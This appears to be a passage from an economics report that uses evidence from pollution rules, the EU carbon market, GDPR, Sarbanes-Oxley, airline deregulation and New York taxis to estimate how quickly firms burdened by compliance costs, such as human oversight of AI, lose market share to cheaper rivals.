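The plants that opened in these counties were unusually large, which may explain why five-year job counts barely reflect the missing plants. Becker and Henderson, in *Effects of Air Quality Regulations on Decisions of Firms in Polluting Industries*, an earlier version of the study, found that new plants in nonattainment areas started 50 to 100 per cent larger than new plants elsewhere, but that plants more than ten years old did not differ in size. Expanding brought the whole plant under stricter rules, so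 owners presumably built at once what they would otherwise have added in stages. Becker and Henderson also estimated in that version that openings fell by 40 to 50 per cent in the later years of regulation. Half as many plants at twice the size provide the same number of jobs at first, so the shortfall appears only as smaller plants in other counties grow to the same size.

Selection can happen through the relocation of new investment, without any existing producer losing customers. Old plants wear out, and their replacements open where costs are lower. Suppose that openings used to balance closures, that 3.7 per cent of plants closed each year, and that the rules raise closures to 4.1 per cent and cut openings by 26 to 45 per cent. The county would eventually have between half and two-thirds as many plants as it would have had without the rules. The number of plants would take about 17 years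 to get halfway to that level, and after ten years it would have fallen by only 11 to 17 per cent.

The speed depends on how often producers close and others replace them. About 13 per cent of new firms close each year, and at that rate the same shift would be half complete in about five years. A young industry could therefore end up with mostly firms without oversight, even if customers never left the firms that had it, as long as founders chose the cheaper arrangement when they started.

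### Moves between counties and protected plants

Greenstone's comparison counts a job twice if it moves from a nonattainment county to an attainment county, as a loss in the first and a gain in the second. If all the lost production moved this way, nonattainment counties lost about 295,000 jobs and the country lost none. Greenstone doubts that it all moved, because counties changed status so often that a company could not be sure of escaping the rules, and because a steelworks or paper mill is expensive to abandon.

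The double counting affects estimates of what the law cost the country, but it matters less for market selection, which is itself a shift from producers with higher costs to producers with lower ones. The half-life calculation should therefore include both the loss to the higher-cost producers and the gain to the lower-cost ones.

A bigger problem for the inference is that a company with mills in both kinds of county can move production between them without losing customers. The costly plant shrinks but the company does not, so the change happens within the firm. The evidence on openings points partly the other way, because Becker and Henderson found a shift towards companies with only one plant. These companies tended to be small enough to attract less regulation, whereas fixed compliance costs fall hardest on small firms.

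Some regulated plants gained. Becker and Henderson found that large plants built before the rules benefited from exemptions for existing facilities. The offset requirement probably protected them too, since a new plant had to find someone in the county willing to cut emissions, and that could be a competitor. Pulp and paper plants under the rules had 2.5 per cent higher TFP when measured by revenue, which could reflect higher prices. The average growth gap therefore includes both plants that the rules harmed and plants that they protected. A firm that chose to keep costly oversight on its own would have no such protection, and might do worse than the average suggests.

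### The European carbon market

In 2005 the European Union introduced a cost that also fell on only some firms. Its emissions trading system covers more than 12,000 power stations and factories in 31 countries. Each must hand over a permit for every tonne of carbon dioxide it emits, and firms can buy and sell permits.

Colmer, Martin and colleagues (2024), in *Does Pricing Carbon Mitigate Climate Change?*, matched regulated French manufacturers to similar unregulated ones and followed both from before the EU's emissions trading system began. Regulated firms cut their emissions by 14 per cent relative to the others in 2005–07 and by 16 per cent in 2008–12. The researchers detected no fall in output or employment, and no signs that firms had moved their polluting work elsewhere, for instance by importing more inputs or buying more electricity. They cite similar studies of other European countries,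 which consistently found no harm to firms' economic performance, though not all found a cut in emissions.

One reason may be that the cost was small. Permit prices rose above €30 a tonne, fell almost to zero by the end of 2007, peaked again in 2008 and then fell to between €8 and €15. Suppose a factory has costs of €10 million and emits 10,000 tonnes. At €15 a tonne, its permits are worth €150,000, or 1.5 per cent of its costs. With a responsiveness of 0.2, that handicap would make the factory about 2.4 per cent smaller than its rivals after eight years. That difference would be hard to detect among French manufacturers because their sales growth varies so much.

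Manufacturers also received most of their permits free in these years. If the factory gets nine-tenths of them free, it pays only €15,000, or 0.15 per cent of its costs. It still has a reason to pollute less, because it can sell any permit it doesn't use. Colmer and colleagues did not study the effect of free permits, because in theory free permits should not change a firm's decision to emit another tonne, and the researchers had no credible way to test this. But a firm's survival depends on its total costs, which free permits reduce.

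Colmer and colleagues explain the steady output by arguing that the carbon price made firms buy better equipment. Suppose a new furnace costs a factory €100,000 a year in interest and wear, and saves €80,000 of fuel and 2,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. Without a carbon price, the factory keeps its old furnace. At €15 a tonne, the new furnace saves another €30,000, so it pays for itself. Each unit of output then takes less fuel, and the factory has no reason to produce less. Colmer and colleagues found that regulated firms had invested in cleaner production, but they rely on their model to link those investments to steady output.

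The European system also gave firms more choice. A European firm could buy permits, change its fuel or replace a furnace, while the EPA often told plants which equipment to install. A law that required a person to approve every decision by an AI system would resemble the American rules. A law that made firms pay for the AI's mistakes would be closer to the European market and would probably cost them less, but firms might then find ways to prevent mistakes without human oversight.

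## Fixed compliance costs: GDPR and Sarbanes-Oxley

The cost of obeying a pollution rule grows with the size of the factory, because a bigger factory needs bigger filters. Other rules, such as those requiring a firm to appoint an officer or keep certain records, cost a small firm almost as much as a large one. The cost of human oversight can follow either pattern, since spending on reviewers rises with output while the cost of a compliance officer stays the same.

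### One oversight team in three firms

Suppose an oversight team of four people costs $600,000 a year and can supervise a firm of any size. Three firms each hire such a team. Before hiring it, each firm has an operating margin of 8 per cent, and none can raise its price.

| Firm's other costs | Cost handicap from the team | Margin after hiring it |
|---|---|---|
| $3 million | 20% | −10.4% |
| $30 million | 2% | 6.2% |
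| $300 million | 0.2% | 7.8% |

The smallest firm loses money from the first year, while the largest barely notices the expense. A team that costs *F* a year takes all the profit of a firm whose revenue is

break-even revenue = F / m

where *m* is the margin before hiring. Here that is $600,000 / 0.08, or $7.5 million. A software company with a margin of 45 per cent could afford the team with revenue of $1.3 million. The light supervision that the European Commission priced for the AI Act would add at most about 0.3 per cent to the costs of a firm that spends €3 million.

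In the model with differentiated products, paying a reviewer for each unit raises a firm's price and loses it some sales. A fixed team adds nothing to the cost of serving one more customer, so the most profitable price stays the same. The $30 million firm therefore keeps its price and its customers, and pays for the team out of profit. In this model, a fixed oversight cost changes a firm's sales only if it forces the firm to close.

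If growth depends on profit, as in the model where a handicapped firm keeps shrinking, a fixed cost becomes a larger handicap as the firm gets smaller. If a US plant's 5 per cent handicap comes from a fixed team, it reaches 10 per cent by the time the plant has halved in size. In a market that isn't growing, that takes about 74 years, compared with 101 under a constant handicap. But if the market grows by 3 per cent a year, the plant grows too, and the team becomes a smaller share of its costs. The plant's size relative to its rivals then never falls below about 77 per cent. A growing firm can't outgrow the cost of a reviewer on every item in the same way.

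### Apps in the Google Play store

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, took effect on 25 May 2018, two years after legislators passed it. It covers any firm that handles the personal data of people in the EU, wherever the firm is based. Firms must let people see, correct and delete their data, keep records of how they use it, and report breaches. Much of this work is the same for an app with a hundred users as for one with a hundred million. Fines can reach €20 million or 4 per cent of yearly revenue, whichever is larger.

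Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play store from July 2016 to October 2019. Nobody publishes a full list of apps, so they started with an incomplete one and added the store's "similar apps" suggestions until these turned up only newly released apps. Every quarter they checked which apps were still in the store. Google shows installations only in broad bands, so they measured use by the number of new user ratings.

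The Google Play store had 2.8 million apps at the end of 2017 and almost a million fewer a year later, a fall of about 32 per cent. About 100,000 apps had been leaving each quarter, but 600,000 left in the quarter when GDPR took effect. About 200,000 new apps arrived each quarter until the middle of 2017, and that rate then halved over about 15 months. Janßen and colleagues estimate that entry fell by 47 per cent after GDPR.

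App launches began to fall before the GDPR applied, while removals peaked when it took effect, as one would expect if the GDPR caused both. A new app takes time to earn back its development cost, so a developer has to consider the law before it applies, whereas an existing app can keep earning until compliance becomes compulsory.

### Whether the GDPR removed them

The study has no control group. In the year after the law took effect, 42 per cent of apps from EU developers disappeared, compared with 38 to 50 per cent, depending on the country, for developers in Israel, India, Japan, Korea, Russia and Taiwan. The law may have affected developers everywhere, since most apps are available worldwide, or something else may have caused the similar rates.

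Google may have caused the spike, because it was removing apps from its store in this period. Janßen and colleagues concluded that Google's rule changes came too early or too late to explain the spike, but the store lost about 117,000 apps on a single day in late March 2018, eight weeks before the GDPR took effect. Thousands of developers are unlikely to have withdrawn their apps on the same day, so Google probably removed them itself. Apple's store had no comparable drop.

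About 30 per cent of apps that asked for sensitive information, such as a phone's location or contacts, disappeared within one quarter, compared with 16 per cent of apps that asked for none. Even the 16 per cent was about four times the usual rate, though those apps were less exposed to a privacy law. If all apps would have disappeared at the 16 per cent rate without the GDPR, the law caused roughly two-fifths of the removals above the usual rate. The share could be higher, because an app that asks for no permissions may still collect data for advertisers. It could also be lower, because Google's own rules penalised apps that asked for sensitive data without a privacy policy.

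The evidence on new apps is stronger, because launches also halved in Apple's store, where Google's clean-up had no effect. A maturing market could still explain part of the fall. Launches on Google's store dropped further in 2020, to about 60,000 a quarter.

### How much the lost apps mattered

The apps that disappeared made up a third of the store but only about 3 per cent of its use. The average surviving app was used about 14 times as much as the average app that disappeared. Many of the apps that disappeared had probably earned almost nothing for years, and any new expense would have been enough to make them close. Counting apps therefore greatly exaggerates how much of the market moved to other apps.

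Developers can also remove an app without closing their firm. Janßen and colleagues surveyed 650 German developers who were still in business in October 2019. One in seven had taken down an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. Deleting an app costs nothing and leaves no building to sell, which helps explain why the change took months, whereas a loss-making care home might stay open until its roof needs replacing.

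The missing launches probably matter more. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 installations fell by 44 per cent, and the number that reached 100,000 fell by 40 per cent, almost as much as launches overall. Developers evidently couldn't tell in advance which apps would succeed, so the law discouraged apps that would have succeeded as well as those that would have failed. A fixed oversight cost could do the same to young AI firms if the law imposed it on all of them.

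### Market concentration among firms that handle data

If compliance is easier for large firms, the GDPR should have shifted business towards them. In *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) looked for this shift among vendors that supply websites with advertising, visitor statistics and similar services. These vendors often receive personal data about a site's visitors. The researchers repeatedly visited more than 27,000 websites during 2018, through a connection that made them appear to be in France, and recorded which vendors each site used.

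They measured concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index,

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + s_N²

where each *s* is a vendor's market share in per cent. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a hundred equal firms score 100. A vendor's share here is its share of all the links between websites and vendors, so the index doesn't show who earned the money.

A week after GDPR took effect, the average site used about 15 per cent fewer vendors. The index of vendor market concentration rose by 17 per cent, from 146 to 171, mainly among vendors that used personal data. In advertising it rose by 25 per cent. Among sites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor's and then dropped one, 99 per cent kept Google's.

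By the end of 2018 the overall index was back where it had started, and advertising was only 6 per cent more concentrated than before. Regulators issued no major fines in this industry until the end of 2020, so websites may have decided that using small vendors was safe after all. Johnson and colleagues also had no clean control group, and the number of vendors per site was already growing before the law. Both problems make the later figures harder to interpret than the sudden change in May.

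The small vendors lost business because their customers dropped them, perhaps out of fear that a less familiar company would break the law. The vendors' own compliance costs may not have mattered. Similar caution could help a firm that keeps human oversight, if its customers are liable for mistakes and consider a supervised supplier safer.

### What compliance costs firms of different sizes

*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) estimates the part of the GDPR's cost that grows with a firm's use of data. It uses records from a large cloud-computing company to compare EU firms with similar US firms. Two years after the law took effect, the EU firms stored 26 per cent less data than the US firms. Demirer and colleagues infer that the law raised the cost of data by 22 per cent on average, and by less at larger firms.

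But data is a small part of most firms' spending. GDPR raised the variable cost of production by 0.6 per cent in software, 0.2 per cent in other services and 0.1 per cent in manufacturing. If firms responded as US factories do, even the increase in software would take centuries to halve a firm. But these estimates leave out fixed costs. Surveys that Demirer and colleagues cite put the total cost of compliance at between $1.7 million for small and medium-sized businesses and $70 million for large ones. The lower figure is 3.4 per cent of yearly costs for a business that spends $50 million a year, while the higher one is 0.35 per cent for a company that spends $20 billion. So the small firm's burden could be about ten times as heavy, though part of it was presumably the one-off cost of preparing.

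Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic (2023), in *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, measured the cost of obeying all regulation and found a much smaller difference between firms. They scored 19,636 work tasks by how closely each relates to regulation, then applied the scores to the jobs and wages at about 1.2 million US workplaces between 2002 and 2014. The average firm spent 1.3 to 3.3 per cent of its wage bill on compliance, depending on how broadly one defines it.

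The share of the wage bill spent on compliance was highest at firms with around 500 employees, where it was 47 per cent higher than at the smallest firms and 18 per cent higher than at the largest. If a firm with 500 employees spends 2 per cent of its wage bill on compliance, the smallest firms spend about 1.4 per cent and the largest about 1.7 per cent. If wages are half of total costs, the mid-sized firm's extra compliance spending is about 0.3 per cent of total costs compared with the smallest firms and 0.15 per cent compared with the largest, which is far too little to drive it out of business.

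This is very different from the worked example, which gives the smallest firm a 20 per cent handicap. One reason is that the law exempts small firms from many rules. Trebbi and colleagues found evidence that these exemptions help explain the low spending, but no evidence that inspectors' leniency towards small firms does. Another reason is that most compliance work grows with the firm. A firm with 50,000 employees is a hundred times the size of one with 500, so if the cost were entirely fixed, its share of the wage bill would be a hundredth as large. The actual share at the largest firms is only about 15 per cent lower. Large firms save by giving the work to specialists, but they still need more specialists as they grow.

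The estimates miss some of the burden on small firms. They leave out the cost of setting up a compliance system and the fees of outside lawyers and accountants, who may do nearly all the compliance work for a firm with ten employees. They also can't include firms that the rules had already closed or kept from opening. Still, a small firm that wanted human oversight would rarely hire a team of four. It would probably ask one employee to check the system's work for a few hours a week, and the checks would be less thorough.

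### Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Section 404 requires listed companies to pay people to check how other people and systems produce the accounts, so it is close to a legal requirement for human oversight. According to *Has Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act Discouraged Corporate Investment* (2018), a post on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, a company must document and test its internal controls, its managers must report on how well the controls work, and an outside auditor must assess the managers' report.

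US companies could delay complying with section 404 of Sarbanes-Oxley if their public float, the market value of shares held by outside investors, was below $75 million. *The Effect of SOX Section 404* (Iliev, 2010) compares companies just above and just below that line. They should be much alike except for the new duty, so a difference between them probably comes from section 404. Iliev found that the rule made companies report their earnings more cautiously, as Congress had intended, but also imposed real costs and, on balance, reduced the market value of small companies.

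A fixed compliance cost takes a larger share of a small company's value. Suppose compliance costs $500,000 a year and investors value a company at ten times its yearly profit. The rule would take $5 million off the company's value, which is about 7 per cent of a company worth $75 million and 0.07 per cent of one worth $7.5 billion. The small company's shareholders bear that loss once, when the share price falls. The company can stay in business as long as it covers its costs, and later buyers of the shares pay a price that already allows for the expense.

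In *Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404's Effect on Financial Reporting Quality* (2010), Agulnik described the prevailing worry that the cost of the auditor's report would lead small companies to delist or deter them from going public. The evidence is unclear on whether the Act reduced the number of new listings or drove foreign companies away from US exchanges.

Even a confirmed wave of departures would be weak evidence about whether firms survive, because a company that leaves the stock market usually keeps its factories, staff and customers. Private owners may buy all the shares. A company with few enough registered shareholders can also stop filing reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, while its shares continue to trade informally. Either way, the company drops the auditor's check on its controls and keeps competing, though its owners can no longer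 raise money from the public so easily.

Congress then removed much of the burden. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 permanently exempted companies with a public float below $75 million from the auditor's report, although their managers still had to assess the controls. In 2012 Congress gave most newly listed companies up to five years without the auditor's report, and in 2020 the SEC extended the exemption to many companies with revenue below $100 million. The smallest companies had received repeated postponements before 2010, so most never paid for the auditor's report. If a law on human oversight of AI followed the same course, small firms would drop their reviewers because they were exempt, long before competition could close any of them.

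## US airlines after deregulation

The factories and care homes bore extra costs because of laws. The older US airlines, such as American, Delta and United, which the industry calls legacy carriers, had a much larger cost disadvantage that they had built up themselves while the law protected them. Until 1978 a federal board set air fares and decided who could fly each route, so an airline that agreed to generous pay could usually cover it. Congress then removed these controls, and new airlines entered with cheaper staff and simpler operations. Southwest, the most successful low-cost carrier, had flown only within Texas until deregulation, because the board had no authority there.

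### Costs and market shares since 1980

Airlines measure unit cost per seat-mile, the cost of flying one seat one mile, whether or not it is occupied. Longer flights cost less per seat-mile, so a fair comparison has to adjust for distance. Borenstein (2011), in *On the Persistent Financial Losses of U.S. Airlines*, adjusted for this and found that legacy carriers' costs were 30 to 60 per cent above those of low-cost carriers for nearly all of the period from 1979 to 2009. The gap averaged about 40 per cent in the last ten years of that period.

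*Commercial Aviation* (2004), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates questions for Congress, found a wider gap. Legacy carriers' costs on a 1,000-mile flight were 45 per cent higher in 2000 and 67 per cent higher in 2003. The 2003 figure is too high because it includes legacy carriers' payments to regional airlines for flying some of their routes, but not the seats on those flights. AVweb's *…Losses In The Equation…*, a trade-press report on the GAO's findings, gives costs of 10 cents and 7.3 cents per seat-mile, a gap of 37 per cent.

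Labour accounted for over 40 per cent of the difference in 2003. Legacy carriers had long-serving staff, expensive pensions and work rules that limited what each employee could do. They also had older aircraft of more types, which spent more of the day on the ground.

| Date | Legacy carriers' extra cost per seat-mile | Low-cost carriers' market share |
|---|---|---|
| About 1980 | 30–60% | A few per cent of domestic passenger-miles |
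| 1998 | 30–60% | 23% of passengers on the main domestic routes, 10.8% of all seat-miles |
| 2003 | 37–67% | 33% of passengers on the main domestic routes, 17.5% of all seat-miles |
| About 2011 | Narrowing | About a quarter of domestic passenger-miles |
| 2024 | No comparable figure | About a third of domestic passenger-miles |

Airlines' market shares depend on how they are measured because low-cost carriers flew shorter routes and hardly any international ones. Southwest flew about 1 per cent of domestic passenger-miles in 1980 and about 17 per cent in 2024.

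### Why a 40 per cent handicap took decades to hurt

After 25 years of competition, the legacy carriers still carried 65 per cent of passengers on the main routes, despite a 40 per cent cost disadvantage. That is about three times the disadvantage that would have wiped out the average British care home's profit in 1998. For most of those 25 years, the legacy carriers could charge more than their rivals.

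Hubs were one reason. After 1978 the legacy carriers routed passengers through a few large airports, which let them offer frequent flights to places with too few passengers to fill direct flights. Few airports have room for two big hubs, so each carrier faced little competition at its own. In 2003, 2,854 of the 5,000 largest domestic routes each had one legacy carrier with more than half the passengers. Most of these were small routes to or from that carrier's hub. When a low-cost airline did enter, the legacy carrier often added flights and cut fares.

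Legacy carriers also controlled much of the space at airports. In 1985 the government created tradeable rights to land at four congested airports and gave most of these rights to the airlines already there. Elsewhere, incumbents often held long leases on gates, sometimes in return for helping to finance the terminal.

Frequent-flyer schemes made customers less sensitive to price. Rewards rose faster than the miles flown, so travellers gained most by staying with one airline, and the obvious choice was the one with the most flights from their local airport. Business travellers were especially valuable because their employers paid the fares while they kept the points. By the late 1990s the legacy carriers' profits depended heavily on a small number of people who bought expensive last-minute tickets.

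This protection weakened before the cost gap narrowed. Borenstein found that the extra amount legacy carriers could charge shrank by more than 60 per cent over 20 years. The GAO attributes part of the pressure on fares to passengers comparing prices online. The average one-way business fare fell from $672 in early 2001 to $607 three years later.

Investors paid for much of the rest. US airlines lost $59 billion (in 2009 dollars) on domestic flights between 1979 and 2009, $54 billion of it after 1999. Losses on international flights brought the total to $67 billion. The book value of shareholders' equity fell from $40 billion at the end of 2000 to $10 billion at the end of 2009.

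Airlines could recover costs that their rivals shared. In early results that Borenstein describes, they passed on changes in airport passenger charges almost entirely within two quarters. Legacy carriers couldn't recover their pension costs in the same way because Southwest didn't have them. Some legacy carriers bought cheaper rivals. In the late 1980s, US Airways bought Pacific Southwest and American bought Air California, which reduced the market share of low-cost carriers.

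### The growth gap

On the 5,000 largest domestic routes, low-cost carriers had 79.8 million passengers in 1998 and 117.1 million in 2003. Legacy carriers had 242.2 million and 231.6 million. The growth gap is

(ln(117.1/79.8) − ln(231.6/242.2)) / 5 ≈ 0.086

or 8.6 percentage points a year. A 40 per cent handicap is 34 log points, which gives a responsiveness of 0.25. The table applies the same method to two other comparisons.

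| Comparison | Growth gap, points a year | Responsiveness | Half-life of the higher-cost group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passengers on the main domestic routes, 1998–2003 | 8.6 | 0.25 | 8 years |
| All passenger-miles, 2000–2003 | 14.4 | 0.43 | 5 years |
| Southwest against all other airlines, domestic, 1980–2024 | 6.8 | 0.20 | 10 years |

These estimates are above the 0.14 for factories owned by mature US firms, though the first two fall to about 0.2 and 0.3 with the GAO's wider cost gap. Even at a responsiveness of 0.43, a firm with a 5 per cent handicap has a half-life of 33 years.

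The half-lives measure a legacy carrier's size relative to its low-cost rivals, which were tiny at first, so they can be short even though the old carriers still lead the industry. From 1998 to 2003 the legacy carriers shrank by 35 per cent relative to the low-cost carriers but lost only 4 per cent of their passengers. If low-cost rivals start with 4 per cent of a market and grow 8.6 percentage points a year faster than everyone else, they need 37 years to reach half of it. Firms without human oversight would face the same delay if they were mostly start-ups, but not if many large firms dropped their reviewers at once.

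Cost is not the only possible explanation for the growth gap, and several other influences probably made it look larger:

- The recession and the attacks of 11 September 2001 reduced business travel, which the legacy carriers relied on most. The number of business travellers fell by 26 per cent in the year to December 2002.
- Legacy carriers handed routes to regional partners, whose capacity grew by 141 per cent between 1998 and 2003. The passenger counts seem to credit these flights to the legacy carrier, but the passenger-mile figures don't, which may be part of the reason the second gap is so much bigger.
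- Low fares attract people who would otherwise have driven or stayed at home, so some of the low-cost carriers' growth took nothing from the legacy carriers.
- Growth itself lowers costs. A growing airline hires junior staff and spreads its overheads over more seats, so the cost gap is partly a result of the growth gap.
- Southwest is the best performer of its kind, and comparing the winner with everyone else exaggerates the effect of low costs.

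Other influences worked in the opposite direction. The government gave airlines $7 billion in direct aid after the 2001 attacks, and three-quarters of the 2003 instalment went to the seven largest legacy carriers. Takeovers also moved passengers from the low-cost group to the legacy group. Quality could have worked in either direction, since Borenstein thought it unclear which group offered better domestic service.

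### Bankruptcy as a way to survive

The legacy carriers tried to cut costs by shrinking. Between October 2001 and the end of 2003 they reduced operating costs by 14.5 per cent but also reduced capacity by 12.6 per cent, so their cost per seat-mile fell by only about 2 per cent. Low-cost carriers spent 9.8 per cent more and flew 26.1 per cent more seat-miles, so their cost per seat-mile fell by 13 per cent. To close the gap, the legacy carriers had to change contracts with their staff, lenders and pensioners.

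Under Chapter 11 of the US bankruptcy code, an airline can keep operating while a court holds off its creditors, and it can ask the court to release it from leases, union contracts and pension plans. GAO's *Commercial Aviation* (2005) counts 162 airline bankruptcies since 1978. Most of the airlines were small and eventually closed, but the four largest cases since 2000 involved carriers with over 40 per cent of US seat capacity.

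| Legacy carrier | Bankruptcy filing | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| TWA | 2001 | American bought it |
| US Airways | 2002 and 2004 | Merged with America West in 2005 and with American in 2013 |
| United | 2002 | Left bankruptcy in 2006 and merged with Continental in 2010 |
| Delta | 2005 | Left bankruptcy in 2007 and bought Northwest in 2008 |
| Northwest | 2005 | Left bankruptcy in 2007 and became part of Delta |
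| American | 2011 | Left bankruptcy in 2013 by merging with US Airways |

United and US Airways ended their pension plans in bankruptcy. The federal pension insurer took on $9.7 billion of the shortfall, and workers and pensioners lost $5.3 billion in benefits that the insurance didn't cover. United's pilots also became 61 per cent more productive, according to *It's the labor costs, stupid*, a post on the airline blog View from the Wing. American won concessions in 2003 by threatening to file for bankruptcy, then spent eight years with higher labour costs than its restructured rivals before it filed too. Continental had cut its costs sharply in its two earlier bankruptcies, but TWA's unit costs rose faster than the rest of the industry's during its first.

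Of the 23 legacy carriers that flew jets in 1978, six were left at the end of 2011, and they had 59 per cent of domestic traffic. That is an exit rate of about 4 per cent a year, close to the 3.7 per cent closure rate of factories in the Clean Air Act study. Most of the 17 that disappeared merged with other airlines, and their aircraft and crews kept flying under another name. Few shut down, as Braniff, Eastern and Pan Am did.

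The airlines' labor costs lasted for decades because unions and pension law protected them, whereas most firms can dismiss human reviewers without going to court. Airlines had already eliminated the flight engineer, the third cockpit position, well before these bankruptcies.

### Low-cost carriers that failed

Most of the new airlines went out of business despite their low costs. Of those that began interstate service by 1984, only seven were still flying in 1990 and two in the early 2010s. Of 18 that started between 1993 and 1995, two lasted through 2012. The low-cost group gained market share because Southwest and a few others grew enough to outweigh the failures.

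Meanwhile, low-cost carriers' cost advantage shrank. Jiang (2014), in *The Evolution of U.S. Airlines' Productivity and Cost Performance*, describes how legacy carriers cut costs and raised productivity between 2004 and 2012, some through bankruptcy and others through mergers. Low-cost carriers' own costs also tend to rise as their staff gain seniority. Skift's *Budget Airlines Now Generate More Unit Revenues Than Legacy Airlines in U.S* (2013) reports that the cost gap had narrowed over the previous five years, and that low-cost carriers earned more per domestic seat-mile than legacy carriers for the first time. Their shorter flights explain part of that difference in revenue.

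The legacy carriers had also found a source of income that was hard to copy. View from the Wing's *Why Airlines Keep Going Bankrupt Even When Flights Are Packed* explains that airlines earn high margins by selling points to credit card companies, and that customers want points they can use for long-haul flights and premium cabins. A small airline with one class of seat has little to offer them. American Express paid Delta about $7 billion in 2024, while the low-cost carrier Spirit had total revenue of about $5 billion. Southwest, under pressure from investors, began charging for checked bags in 2025 after decades of carrying them free.

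Spirit shut down despite having some of the lowest costs per seat-mile in the country. A federal judge blocked its sale to JetBlue in January 2024. It filed for bankruptcy that November, having lost more than $2.5 billion since the start of 2020. It left bankruptcy, cut almost 4,000 jobs and 200 routes in 2025, and filed again that August. On 2 May 2026, after talks on a $500 million government rescue failed, Spirit Airlines (2026) announced that it was winding down and cancelled all its flights. It has since been selling its remaining assets. ch-aviation's *US lawmakers question Google's Spirit data deal* reports a planned $10 million sale of Spirit's internal data to Google for training AI.

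The causes of Spirit's collapse are disputed. The company blamed a rise in fuel prices caused by the war with Iran. The US transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, said Spirit had been in trouble long before the war and that its low-cost model "wasn't working", according to CBS News' *Spirit Airlines shutting down after failed effort at government rescue deal*. In Law360's *How Spirit's 1st Bankruptcy Sowed The Seeds Of Its Collapse*, lawyers at the firm Cleary argue that during its first bankruptcy, Spirit made too little use of the powers the bankruptcy code gives a company to change its operations. The legacy carriers had used those powers to cut wages and pensions.

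Spirit's costs were low, but its revenue per seat was even lower. Anyone forecasting from costs alone would have expected it to outlast Delta. Forecasts about oversight could go wrong in the same way, because an established insurer that keeps its claims reviewers may have loyal customers, a known name and years of data that a cheaper start-up lacks. Those assets would not protect the reviewers' jobs, however, since customers would stay loyal for some time after the insurer dismissed the reviewers. A new insurer that wanted human review from the start would have the higher costs without the loyal customers. Incumbents protected mainly by a licence can also lose ground much faster than the airlines did, as New York's taxis did to ride-hailing.

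## New York taxis and ride-hailing

A yellow taxi in New York needs a medallion, a licence to pick up passengers who hail it in the street. The city issues a fixed number of medallions, currently about 13,600, and owners can sell or lease them to drivers. The city's Taxi and Limousine Commission (TLC) also sets taxi fares and decides which cars may serve as taxis. The ride-hailing apps Uber and Lyft arrived in 2011 and 2014, and most of these rules did not apply to them. Their drivers needed a city licence and could not accept street hails, but the companies set their own fares and, until 2018, could add as many cars as they liked.

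Taxis lost market share much faster than the older airlines did, partly because their costs were higher, but also because ride-hailing was more convenient and Uber's investors covered years of losses.

### Trips and market share

The city's records of Uber trips begin in 2015.

| Period | Yellow taxi trips a day | Ride-hailing trips a day | Yellow taxis' share of all trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 2011 | Over 500,000 | Almost none | – |
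| 2015 | 410,000 in January | 99,000 (Uber only) | – |
| 2016 | 359,000 | 254,000 | 47% |
| 2017 | 311,000 | 435,000 | 36% |
| January–June 2018 | 296,000 | 601,000 | 30% |
| 2019 | About 235,000 | – | – |
| 2025 | About 134,000 | 666,000 | 15% |

The figures for 2016 to 2018 come from the New York City Taxi and Limousine Commission's *2018 TLC Factbook* (2018), and "all trips" includes green taxis and other booked cars. The 2011 figure comes from Smart Cities Dive's *How much market share are New York's yellow cabs losing to Uber?* (2016), and the 2015 figures come from Schneider's analysis of city records, *Taxi, Uber, and Lyft Usage in New York City* (2016). In *Testimony of Acting Commissioner Evan Hines* (2026), Hines told the city council that passengers took over 320 million trips in 2025, including 243 million by ride-hailing and 28 million in other booked cars, which leaves about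 49 million for taxis. The 2019 estimate is based on his statement that taxi trips were at 57 per cent of their 2019 level.

The middle of the 2018 period is 1.75 years after the middle of 2016, so the half-life of the taxis' share was

0.69 × 1.75 / ln(46.9/29.5) ≈ 2.6 years

The table below adds two half-lives. One is for taxi trips relative to ride-hailing trips, the measure earlier sections used, and the other is for taxi trips alone.

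| Measure | 2016 to early 2018 | Early 2018 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow taxis' share of all trips | 2.6 years | 7.6 years |
| Yellow taxi trips relative to ride-hailing | 1.2 years | 5.6 years |
| Yellow taxi trips alone | 6.3 years | 6.3 years |

Between 2016 and early 2018, the growth gap between taxis and ride-hailing was 60 percentage points a year, with 49 points from ride-hailing's growth and 11 from the fall in taxi trips. This was about seven times the gap between the older US airlines and their low-cost rivals. Ride-hailing gained 347,000 trips a day, but the whole market grew by 237,000, so people would otherwise have made about two-thirds of the new trips by subway or on foot, or not at all. Between January 2015 and January 2016, by contrast, Schneider found that yellow taxis lost 60,000 trips a day while Uber gained 70,000. Viewing NYC's *Ride-Sharing Services Like Lyft and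 Via Now Have 65% More Pickups* reports that by February 2017 the apps were making more trips than yellow and green taxis combined.

### The cost of the medallion

At the peak in 2014, a medallion sold for more than $1 million. In 2016 the average medallion produced 26 trips a day at an average fare of $13.61, or about $131,000 a year. Someone who had borrowed $1 million at 5 per cent would have paid 38 per cent of that, $50,000, in interest. By 2018 some medallions were selling for less than $200,000. A buyer who borrowed $200,000 at the same rate would have paid $10,000 a year in interest, about 9 per cent of a taxi's annual fares at the time.

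Uber was keeping 20 to 25 per cent of its drivers' fares at the time. So by 2018 a new medallion buyer paid less for the right to drive a taxi than an Uber driver paid in commission, although the commission also bought a supply of customers. Taxis kept losing share anyway, perhaps partly because the Taxi and Limousine Commission (TLC) sets the fare, so a cheaper medallion couldn't lead to a cheaper ride.

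A medallion's price depends on what a taxi can earn, so this part of the handicap shrank as customers left. A reviewer's salary doesn't fall in the same way, because an engineer who checks code can move to another employer. The firm has to keep paying the market wage however many customers it loses.

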